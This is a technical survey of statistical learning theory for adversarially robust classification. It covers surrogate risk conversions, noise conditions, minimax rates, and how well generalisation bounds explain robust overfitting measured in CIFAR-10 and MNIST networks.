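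A classifier with a low robust logistic risk can still have a high robust error rate. Suppose the only inputs are −1 and 1, each label is decided by a fair coin toss, and an attacker can replace either input with the other. A score of 0 everywhere has the lowest possible robust logistic risk. Scores of −0.01 at −1 and 0.01 at 1 have almost the same risk, but the attacker can always choose the input whose score has the wrong sign, so the robust error is 1. Raising the classification threshold from 0 to 0.02 makes the classifier always predict −1, which reduces its robust error to 1/2, the lowest possible. Li and Telgarsky prove that, in general, the excess robust error with the best threshold is at most about 1.22 times the square root of the excess robust logistic risk, so an excess logistic risk of 0.01 guarantees an excess error of at most about 0.12.

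## When does a robust learning problem have low enough noise for fast rates?

For robust losses, the Bernstein condition applies to g_f, the robust loss of f minus that of f*, where f* is the predictor in F with the lowest robust risk. Localisation gives a rate faster than 1/√n if, for some β > 0, every f in F satisfies

Var(g_f) ≤ B(Pg_f)^β.

The noise is always low enough for losses between 0 and 1 if the best robust risk is zero. The robust loss of f* is then zero on almost every example, so g_f is the robust loss of f. Its variance is at most its mean, as for any loss between 0 and 1, which gives β = 1 and B = 1. The argument works for any attack. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, notes that some classifier has zero robust risk whenever the two classes lie more than 2ε apart. F must contain that classifier for the argument to apply.

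If the best robust risk is R* > 0, a similar argument gives only Var(g_f) ≤ Pg_f + 2R*. This bound stops shrinking once the excess risk falls well below R*, which is where optimistic rates become slow. A fast rate beyond that point requires an assumption about noise.

### The best prediction depends on neighbouring inputs

With an attacker, changing the prediction at x can change the robust loss of every example within ε of x, so the best prediction at x no longer depends only on which label is more likely there.

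Suppose 80% of examples are negative and follow a Gaussian distribution with mean −1, and 20% are positive and follow one with mean 1, both with standard deviation 1. Without an attacker, the best classifier predicts +1 above 0.69, where the two labels are equally likely. If an attacker can move inputs by up to ε, a classifier with cut-off a fails on positive examples below a + ε and on negative examples above a − ε. Let p₁ and p₀ be the densities of positive and negative examples, including their shares of the data. Raising the cut-off slightly adds errors in proportion to p₁(a + ε) and removes errors in proportion to p₀(a − ε). At the best cut-off, these balance:

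p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε).

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) uses conditions of this kind to find the best robust classifiers on a line. For ε = 0.5, the solution is a cut-off at a = 1.39, although an input there has label +1 with probability 80%. The robust risk is 0.186 at this cut-off and 0.208 at the ordinary one, so the ordinary cut-off is worse than always predicting −1. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) proves that in Gaussian problems with unequal class sizes, no classifier minimises both the ordinary and the robust risk.

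### Massart's condition does not guarantee a fast robust rate

Let x be uniform on [0, 1], and let the label be 1 with probability 10% when x < 1/2 and 90% when x > 1/2. This distribution satisfies Massart's condition, and without an attacker the Bernstein condition holds for thresholds with β = 1 and B = 1.25.

Now let ε = 0.05. For every cut-off a between 0.45 and 0.55, p₁(a + ε) and p₀(a − ε) both equal 0.9, so all these cut-offs have the same robust risk, 0.19. But the cut-offs 0.45 and 0.55 have different robust losses on 18% of examples. The difference between their losses has mean 0 and variance 0.18, so the Bernstein condition fails for every β > 0.

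An exact tie does not prevent a fast rate, because every tied cut-off is optimal. Koltchinskii's remedy, which compares each predictor with its closest minimiser, works here. A cut-off of 0.55 + s has excess risk 0.8s, and its robust losses differ from those of 0.55 on a share s of examples, which again gives B = 1.25. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) describes another problem, without an attacker, in which the Bernstein condition fails but empirical risk minimisation still has a fast rate.

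A near-tie is more serious. Suppose 14% of labels above 1/2 are wrong, instead of 10%. The best cut-off is then 0.55, and a cut-off of 0.45 has an excess robust risk of 0.004. With 10,000 examples, the difference between the two cut-offs' robust training errors has a standard deviation of about 0.004, so the worse cut-off has the lower training error about one time in six.

If the extra noise shrinks like 1/√n and may lie on either side of 1/2, no learner can reliably tell which side has it. Any learner that returns a threshold therefore has an expected excess robust risk of order 1/√n in at least one of the two cases. Both cases satisfy Massart's condition with γ at least 0.36 once the extra noise is below 4%, and without an attacker the rate for both would be 1/n.

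### Measuring excess from the ordinary Bayes risk

The ordinary noise conditions do carry over if we change the baseline. Let W_f be the robust loss of f minus the ordinary loss of the Bayes classifier on the same example. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that Tsybakov's condition, with exponent α in the form that Hanneke and colleagues use, implies

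Var(W_f) ≤ C(PW_f)^α

for every classifier f and every attack radius. If f gives the same label throughout U(x), the attack has no effect at x, and disagreeing with the Bayes classifier costs |2η(x) − 1|, as in ordinary learning. If f gives both labels in U(x), the attack always succeeds, and the expected cost is at least 1/2. A classifier with small PW_f can therefore have few such inputs.

However, PW_f usually cannot reach zero. Its value for f* is the best robust risk in F minus the ordinary Bayes risk, which we can call Δ. In the uniform example, Δ is 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09. Since g_f = W_f − W_f*, the variance of g_f is at most a constant times (Pg_f + Δ)^α. Under Massart's condition, for a class of adversarial VC dimension a, localisation then gives an excess robust risk of order

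√(Δa/(γn)) + a/(γn),

up to logarithms. For a fixed γ, this improves on the optimistic rate because Δ replaces R*. If ε is only 0.005 in the uniform example, R* is 0.109 but Δ is 0.009. If F contains the Bayes classifier and no data lie within ε of its boundary, Δ is zero and the robust rate is as fast as the ordinary one.

Zhang and colleagues use their variance bound to choose among N classifiers on n₂ fresh examples. With high probability, the chosen classifier satisfies

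PW ≤ (1 + τ)/(1 − τ) · (smallest PW among the N) + C_τ(log N/n₂)^(1/(2 − α))

for any τ between 0 and 1. The second term is fast, but the first multiplies a quantity that is at least Δ if all N classifiers belong to F. With τ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.09, this multiplication alone adds 0.02, however large n₂ is.

### Gaussian classes

A model of the data can give a rate of 1/n even when the Bernstein condition would not. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) assumes that the labels ±1 are equally common and that inputs with label y follow a Gaussian with mean yμ and covariance Σ. The attacker may add any perturbation of norm at most ε.

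One possible attack shifts the two means towards each other, to ±(μ − z), where z is the perturbation that brings them closest in units of the noise. The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r is the distance left between the means, in the same units. The lowest robust risk of any classifier is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds r/2. This is 16% for r = 2 and 2.3% for r = 4.

The ratio depends on how μ is spread over the pixels. Suppose 784 pixels have independent noise of variance 1, and the attack is ℓ∞ with ε = 6/28. If μ equals 6/28 in every pixel, the attacker can erase the difference between the classes, so no classifier does better than guessing. If μ is instead 6 in one pixel and 0 elsewhere, the ordinary risk is the same as in the first case, but the lowest robust risk is about four in a billion.

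Dan and colleagues' learner estimates μ and Σ, computes z for these estimates, and returns the best linear classifier for the shifted means. If r is bounded away from zero, its excess robust risk is at most of order

e^(−r²/8) · r · D/n.

The estimates of μ and Σ have errors of order √(D/n). The robust risk has zero gradient at the best weights, so small estimation errors raise it only in proportion to their square, which is of order D/n.

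For the lower bound, suppose the attacker always uses the fixed shift. The learner then faces an ordinary problem with means ±(μ − z), for which earlier work gives a lower bound of order e^(−r²/8)·D/(rn). The upper bound is therefore loose by at most a factor of order r².

The faster estimation rate, D/n, depends on the Gaussian model. Moving the boundary by a small distance s changes the robust loss on a share of examples proportional to s and raises the risk in proportion to s². The Bernstein exponent is therefore 1/2, and localisation alone would give (D/n)^(2/3). For D = 784 and n = 60,000, that is 0.055, compared with 0.013 for D/n.

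The attack changes the constant but not the dependence on n. For example, if Σ is the identity, μ has length 3 and an ℓ₂ attacker has ε = 1, then r falls from 6 to 4, and the exponential factor becomes about 12 times as large.

The learner must also converge to the best robust classifier. Schmidt and colleagues used their estimate of μ as the weight vector. With more data, this approaches the best ordinary classifier for independent noise, so its excess robust risk generally levels off above zero.

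### Label noise after the attack

Li and Telgarsky bound excess robust error in terms of the square root of excess surrogate risk. Frank shows that a linear bound holds if the labels remain informative after an optimal attack.

Suppose the attacker moves every example by at most ε before anyone chooses the classifier, so as to make the lowest achievable error on the attacked data as high as possible. By a minimax theorem, this error equals the lowest robust risk of any classifier. Let η*(x) be the probability of label 1 at x after such an attack. If some attack that is optimal in the same sense for the surrogate loss φ satisfies |η*(x) − 1/2| ≥ γ at almost every attacked input, then

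excess robust error ≤ 2.62/(φ(0) − c(γ)) · excess robust surrogate risk,

provided the denominator is positive. Here c(γ) is the lowest expected loss that any score achieves when one label has probability 1/2 − γ.

For the logistic loss and γ = 1/4, the factor is 20. If the excess logistic risk is 0.0001, the linear bound limits the excess error to 0.002, while Li and Telgarsky's bound, which assumes the best threshold, limits it to 0.012. The linear bound is smaller only when the excess logistic risk is below about 0.004.

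A linear conversion gives the excess error the same rate as the surrogate, whereas a square-root conversion gives a slower one. The linear conversion doesn't speed up the learning of the surrogate itself.

Massart's condition on the original data does not guarantee Frank's condition. In the uniform example with 10% noise and ε = 0.05, an optimal attack moves the positive examples between 0.5 and 0.6 left by ε and the negative examples between 0.4 and 0.5 right by ε. Both labels are then equally common between 0.45 and 0.55. Frank leaves open which properties of the data guarantee low noise after the attack, but gives one example where the noise stays low. The label probability is 1/4 on one interval and 3/4 on another, with a gap of at least 2ε between them. An attack then cannot raise the lowest achievable error, so γ remains 1/4.

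For two overlapping Gaussians of equal size and variance on a line, the optimal attack shifts each by ε towards the other. Some attacked inputs still have label probabilities close to 1/2, so the linear bound for the logistic loss does not apply. Frank proves a more general conversion, which here bounds the excess error by (excess logistic risk)^(1/4), up to constant and logarithmic factors. The bound weakens as ε approaches half the distance between the means, where the two attacked classes coincide.

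The noise condition is not needed in two cases. If the best robust risk is zero, the conversion is linear with factor 1/φ(0), or about 1.44 for the logistic loss, because every successful attack produces an input with loss at least φ(0). *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that the ramp loss has a linear conversion for every distribution. No convex loss has a conversion that works for all distributions.

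### Networks that only approximate the target

Excess risk within a class leaves out the error of the best predictor in that class. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) includes this approximation error. The target is the function with the lowest robust risk among functions of Hölder smoothness s (roughly, those with s bounded derivatives). The learner minimises the empirical robust risk over feedforward networks with a limited Lipschitz constant. A looser limit allows a better approximation but increases the generalisation error.

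For a Lipschitz loss and an ℓ∞ attack, balancing these errors gives an excess robust risk of order n^(−s/(2D + 3s)), up to a logarithm, plus a term proportional to ε. For squared loss in regression, the exponent for the squared error on clean inputs improves to 2s/(2D + 5s), but the attack term becomes n^((D + 1)/(2D + 5s))·ε, which grows with n unless ε shrinks.

These exponents are below 1/3 and 2/5 respectively for any smoothness, so both rates are slower than 1/√n, although the squared-loss rate is faster than the general one.

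Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, find the best rate that any estimator can guarantee. They compare the prediction at an attacked input x′ with the true regression function at x. For squared error, the minimax rate is

n^(−2s/(2s + D)) + ε^(2·min(s, 1)).

The first term is the ordinary rate. The second remains even if the learner knows the true function, because the function can change by order ε^min(s, 1) within U(x). Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, had found the same two-part structure for the largest error over all inputs.

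With s = 2, and leaving out the attack terms, halving the error requires the sample to grow by these factors:

| Rate | D = 10 | D = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz loss, Liu and colleagues | 8,192 | 2^787 |
| Squared loss, Liu and colleagues | 181 | about 2^395 |
| Squared error, Peng and Yang's minimax rate | 11 | 2^197 |

An estimator can have low ordinary error and still miss the minimax rate under attack. It can be badly wrong at eⁿ evenly spaced points on a line without changing its average error, but even an attacker who can move inputs by only ε = e^(−n) can always reach one of them. Peng and Yang's estimator prevents this by fitting a polynomial on each cell of a grid whose cells are at least of order ε wide.

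### Minimax rates for classification

In classification, a small perturbation near the decision boundary can flip the label, so the attack term also depends on the boundary's shape. Liu and colleagues' bound has an attack term of order ε, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it requires the label probability to stay at least a fixed distance from 1/2 everywhere. Under that condition, a continuous label probability on the unit cube can never cross 1/2.

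Zhang and colleagues allow crossings. They assume that the inputs fill the unit cube with a density bounded above and below, and that η has smoothness s. Let κ = α/(1 − α) be the power of t in Tsybakov's condition. If κs ≤ D and κ·min(s, 1) ≤ 1, the minimax excess of the robust risk over the ordinary Bayes risk under an ℓ₂ attack is of order

n^(−s(1 + κ)/(2s + D)) + ψ(ε),

where ψ(ε) is ε^(s(1 + κ)/(s + 1)) if κs < 1 and ε if κs > 1. (At κs = 1, it is ε, with an extra logarithm if s > 1.) The first term can be faster than 1/√n. For example, it is n^(−2/3) when D = 2, s = 2 and κ = 1. The whole rate is fast only if ε also shrinks quickly enough as n grows.

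The attack term comes from small regions where the more likely label changes. Suppose η rises above 1/2 by about h^s on an interval of width h. A classifier that ignores the interval adds about h^(s+1) to its ordinary risk. A classifier that labels the interval correctly adds about ε to its risk under attack, because an attacker can change its predictions near the interval's edges. The unavoidable increase in risk is about the smaller of the two, and if κs < 1, a distribution can contain many such intervals. When η has different smoothness in different directions, the least smooth direction determines the attack term, while the first term depends on an average over all directions.

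The best robust classifier may therefore ignore intervals that the best ordinary classifier would label correctly. For D = 1, s = 1, κ = 1/2 and ε = 1/√n, the minimax robust rate is n^(−3/8). A learner that must also achieve the best ordinary rate, n^(−1/2), can guarantee a robust rate of only n^(−1/3). For a million examples, ignoring constants, these robust rates are 0.0056 and 0.010.

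## Do the bounds explain the gap measured in trained networks?

The usual test case is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps in the direction that FGSM uses and moves the image back into U(x) whenever a step takes it outside. PGD can miss a damaging perturbation, so the robust errors below are lower bounds on the true values.

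### The measured gap

In 2018, Madry and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10. It classified 47% of attacked test images correctly. Yin and colleagues put its accuracy on attacked training images at about 96%, and Xiao and colleagues at nearly 100%, so the gap was about 50 percentage points. For the methods of Gowal and colleagues (2020) and Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), Xiao and colleagues give accuracies of about 80% on attacked training images and 60% on attacked test images.

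If the 2018 training accuracy was 96%, the gap fell by 29 points between 2018 and 2021, with 13 points coming from higher test accuracy and 16 from lower training accuracy. The 2021 figures are five years old. Even if test accuracy has risen since then, the gap may not have narrowed, because training accuracy may have risen too.

The gap between training and test error is much smaller after ordinary training than after adversarial training. *On Robust Overfitting* (Tian and Mao, 2023) compares two CIFAR-10 networks with almost no training error. The test error is about 4% on clean images for the ordinarily trained network and 44% on attacked images for the adversarially trained one.

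### ℓ1 regularisation and image size

For linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks, the theory predicts that the attack's contribution to the complexity grows with the number of pixels D if images keep a fixed length, and that limiting ‖w‖₁ removes this growth. Yin and colleagues ran experiments on linear classifiers and neural networks. They report that the robust gap grew with D and that ℓ1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, could reduce it.

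Both results are in the direction the theory predicts, but neither tests the size of a bound, and both have other possible explanations. When images keep a fixed length, raising D also makes the attack stronger relative to the image, which could widen the gap regardless of the Rademacher complexity. Many kinds of regularisation also narrow generalisation gaps, often by raising the training error. A sharper test would compare ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties that give the same robust training loss, since the theory predicts that only the ℓ1 penalty removes the dependence on D.

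### Weight norms in VGG networks

Xiao and colleagues tested their deep-network bound on 88 VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range and used 20 PGD steps in training and 40 in testing.

The bound is a product C·W. The factor C contains the sample size, depth, width, image size and attack radius. The factor W is the product of the layers' Frobenius norms divided by the margin γ, so it depends on how training went. The margin γ is the 5th percentile of the training margins, which are measured on attacked images if the network was adversarially trained.

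For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 they report four gaps:

| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45% |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34% |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90% |

Xiao and colleagues set aside the zero gap, because a network that fails on every attacked image has nothing to generalise. They argue that C·W increases in the same order as the other three gaps. The 10.45% and 26.34% gaps differ only in the training method, so they attribute the increase to W. The 26.34% and 58.90% gaps differ only in the loss, so they attribute that increase to C.

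The measurements support the first half of this argument. Adversarially trained networks had larger weight norms than ordinary ones in every VGG architecture, and slightly smaller margins. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, lowered the norms and improved generalisation. It also made the training images harder to fit, and at a decay of 0.01 training failed completely. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a network may need large weights to fit attacked images at all. If so, the difficulty of the task could cause both the large norms and the large gap.

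The second half is much weaker, because it compares the weight-cover bound for attacked images with the bound of Golowich and colleagues for clean ones. As in the earlier three-layer example, nearly all of the difference in C comes from covering every weight separately. For pixel values up to 1, the attack itself raises the bound by only about 3%, which does not explain a gap 2.2 times as large.

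W also fails to rank different architectures by their gaps. The product of norms grows by several orders of magnitude from VGG-11 to VGG-19, but the plotted gaps do not grow comparably. Xiao and colleagues attribute the larger norms to the larger number of weights, and compare only networks of the same architecture.

### The objection to uniform convergence

The generalisation gap for the 0-1 loss cannot exceed 1, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds for VGG networks exceed 10⁹. If the norms and margins stayed the same, reducing a bound of 10⁹ to 1 would take 10¹⁸ times as many training images.

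Even with better constants, a uniform bound for an architecture would be loose for some networks, because it has to cover every network with that architecture, including the worst one. The two VGG-19 networks in the table differ only in their weights, but on clean images one has a gap of 26% and the other 10%. A valid uniform bound for all VGG-19 networks must therefore be at least 26% for clean images on this sample, and at least 59% for attacked images.

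Robust overfitting is a further difficulty. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, credit Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) with documenting this on several datasets and showing that stopping early matches many of the gains that others had attributed to new training methods. A bound that depends only on the architecture gives the same value at the peak and at the end of training, because the architecture does not change.

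Defenders of norm-based bounds reply that a bound can be numerically useless and still rank networks correctly, since multiplying every bound by 10⁹ leaves their order unchanged. Yin and colleagues note that in ordinary learning, norm-based bounds divided by the margin tend to match experimental results. These bounds can also change during training, because the norms and margins change. The theorem requires the limits on the norms to be fixed before seeing the data, but applying it to a whole grid of limits at once gets around this and only slightly increases the confidence term.

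The VGG results only partly support this reply. Within one architecture, W ranks the two training methods correctly, but it does not rank architectures correctly. Comparing fully trained networks also cannot show whether W starts to rise when robust overfitting begins. Even a perfect ranking would be weak evidence for the theory behind the bound, because any quantity that increases with the difficulty of fitting the training images could produce the same ranking.

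### Stability of the training algorithm

Algorithmic stability bounds the gap of the network that training returns, not of every network in the class. A training algorithm is β-stable if replacing one training example changes the trained network's expected loss on any example by at most β. The expected generalisation gap is then at most β. If we replace training example i with a fresh example z and retrain, the new network's loss on z equals, on average, the old network's loss on example i, because the two examples have swapped roles. By stability, the old network's expected loss on z is within β of the new network's. The old network was not trained on z, so its expected loss on z is its risk.

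For ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a smooth loss, Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that β is of order T^q/n after T steps, for some q between 0 and 1. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, report that the corresponding bound for adversarial training is

T^q/n + T^q·ε.

The second term does not shrink with more data and grows as training continues, which matches robust overfitting. With 50,000 images and ε = 8/255, the second term is about 1,600 times the first, ignoring constants.

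The extra term arises because the maximum over U(x) puts kinks in the loss. For example, if a classifier has score wx, the input is 0, and the loss is −wx′ at the attacked input x′, the robust loss is ε|w|. Its slope jumps from −ε to ε at w = 0. Two training runs whose weights are just either side of zero therefore move in opposite directions, and one step of size α can leave them nearly 2αε apart.

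Xiao, Zhang and colleagues remove this term by changing the algorithm. They keep a second copy u of the weights and train w on the robust loss plus a penalty (p/2)‖w − u‖². They then move u part of the way towards w, and repeat. The penalty stops a kink from sending two runs far apart, and the bound returns to order T^q/n. They report that the method reduces robust overfitting in practice, and they attribute the remaining gap to the limited number of training images.

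This is an upper bound, so its growth with T does not prove that the gap must grow. The analysis also assumes that the loss without an attacker is smooth in the weights. ReLU networks break this assumption even in ordinary training, where overfitting of this kind is rare, so kinks in the loss probably do not explain robust overfitting on their own.

### Harder images as training proceeds

Tian and Mao looked for the cause in the attacked images. PGD attacks the current network, so the distribution of attacked images changes as the weights do. At selected checkpoints during adversarial training, they attacked all the training and test images and saved the results. They then trained a new network from random weights on the saved training images, with no further attack, and tested it on the saved test images.

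Between the 80th and 120th checkpoints, the new network's average test error rose from 3.6% to 23.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 19% to 49% on CIFAR-100. Robust overfitting began at the same time as this rise. On a reduced version of ImageNet, both the rise and the overfitting began earlier. On MNIST, robust overfitting did not occur and the new network's error stayed low. Stronger weight decay during adversarial training reduced both the robust gap and the new network's error.

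The new network shares no weights with the old one, so its difficulty must come from the saved images. This may be partly because PGD uses the true label to choose each perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. That could explain why the early error of 3.6% is slightly below the roughly 4% that Tian and Mao quote for clean images. If the perturbations later become less regular, a network can no longer use them to infer the label.

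Tian and Mao's own explanation is similar. They prove a generalisation bound for the attacked images that depends on local dispersion, a measure of how widely the perturbations spread. As training proceeds, the perturbations get smaller but point in more varied directions. A uniform bound over all images of a given length cannot reflect this change, because the length of the attacked images hardly changes. The evidence for their explanation is still a correlation, and the error of 23.9% is well below the 44% that they quote for attacked test images. Harder images may therefore account for only part of the gap.

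### Lipschitz constants and the law of robustness

The law of robustness concerns networks that fit noisy labels. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that, for certain well-spread data distributions in D dimensions, a network with P parameters that fits n noisy labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(nD/P). Fitting the labels smoothly therefore takes about nD parameters, or 47 million for the 60,000 images of MNIST. Wu and colleagues (2023) proved a weaker lower bound, of order n^(1/D), that holds for any bounded data. Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalisation, and Mandal and colleagues claim to settle this in a February 2026 preprint.

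Suppose label noise keeps every predictor's mean squared error on new data at v or above, and a predictor with Lipschitz constant L has a clean training error of v − a. An attack of radius ε moves each prediction by at most Lε, so it raises the training error by at most 2Lε√v + L²ε². It cannot lower the error on new data. The robust gap is therefore at least

a − 2Lε√v − L²ε².

With v = 0.25, a = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is 0.048 for L = 5 and negative for L = 10. It comes entirely from ordinary overfitting to noise. Without an attacker, the bound would equal a, which is 0.1 here, so the attack only weakens it. The bound therefore cannot explain why robust gaps exceed ordinary ones.

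The preprint also bounds the complexity of the robust losses for the class of all L-Lipschitz functions with values in [−1, 1]. The highest and lowest values of such a function over U(x) are themselves L-Lipschitz functions of x. The worst squared error occurs at one of these two values, so the robust losses have at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the ordinary ones. This argument removes the maximum over U(x) without a formula for the attack, but only because the class contains every L-Lipschitz function. For a fixed architecture, the highest value over U(x) is generally not the output of another network in the class.

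The class of all Lipschitz functions is also extremely large. Combining the two results gives a lower bound on L of order n^(1/D) when the attack is small enough, the same order that Wu and colleagues found without an attacker. For MNIST, n^(1/D) is barely above 1. Localisation does not help, because the complexity bound at radius r is of order (1 + L·diam)·n^(−1/D) + √(r/n), where diam is the diameter of the input space, and the first term does not depend on r.

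Mandal and colleagues compared the two laws on MNIST. They trained convolutional networks with 25,000 to 2.4 million parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 images, in 100 combinations, and stopped each run once the test loss had failed to improve for ten epochs. They estimated L as the steepest change in any output between two training images, dropped the few estimates that were zero, and fitted a power law:

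| | Exponent of n | Exponent of P |
|---|---|---|
| Measured (95% interval) | 0.16 (0.11 to 0.21) | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.06) |
| Bubeck and Sellke | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, with D = 10 | 0.1 | 0 |

They conclude that the results are closer to the law of Wu and colleagues. But the prediction of 0.1 depends on setting D to 10, an estimate of the effective dimension of the digits. The prediction also lies just below the measured interval, whose unrounded lower end is 0.105. The fitted power law explains only 31% of the variation in the logarithm of L.

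The experiment cannot refute either law, because both laws are lower bounds on L and so is the steepest slope between training images. The true constant could be large enough to satisfy both. Some of the growth with n may come from the method of measurement, because 10,000 images have about 100 times as many pairs as 1,000, and the maximum over more pairs tends to be higher. Mandal and colleagues report no adversarial training and no robust error in this experiment, so it does not test the link with robust generalisation.
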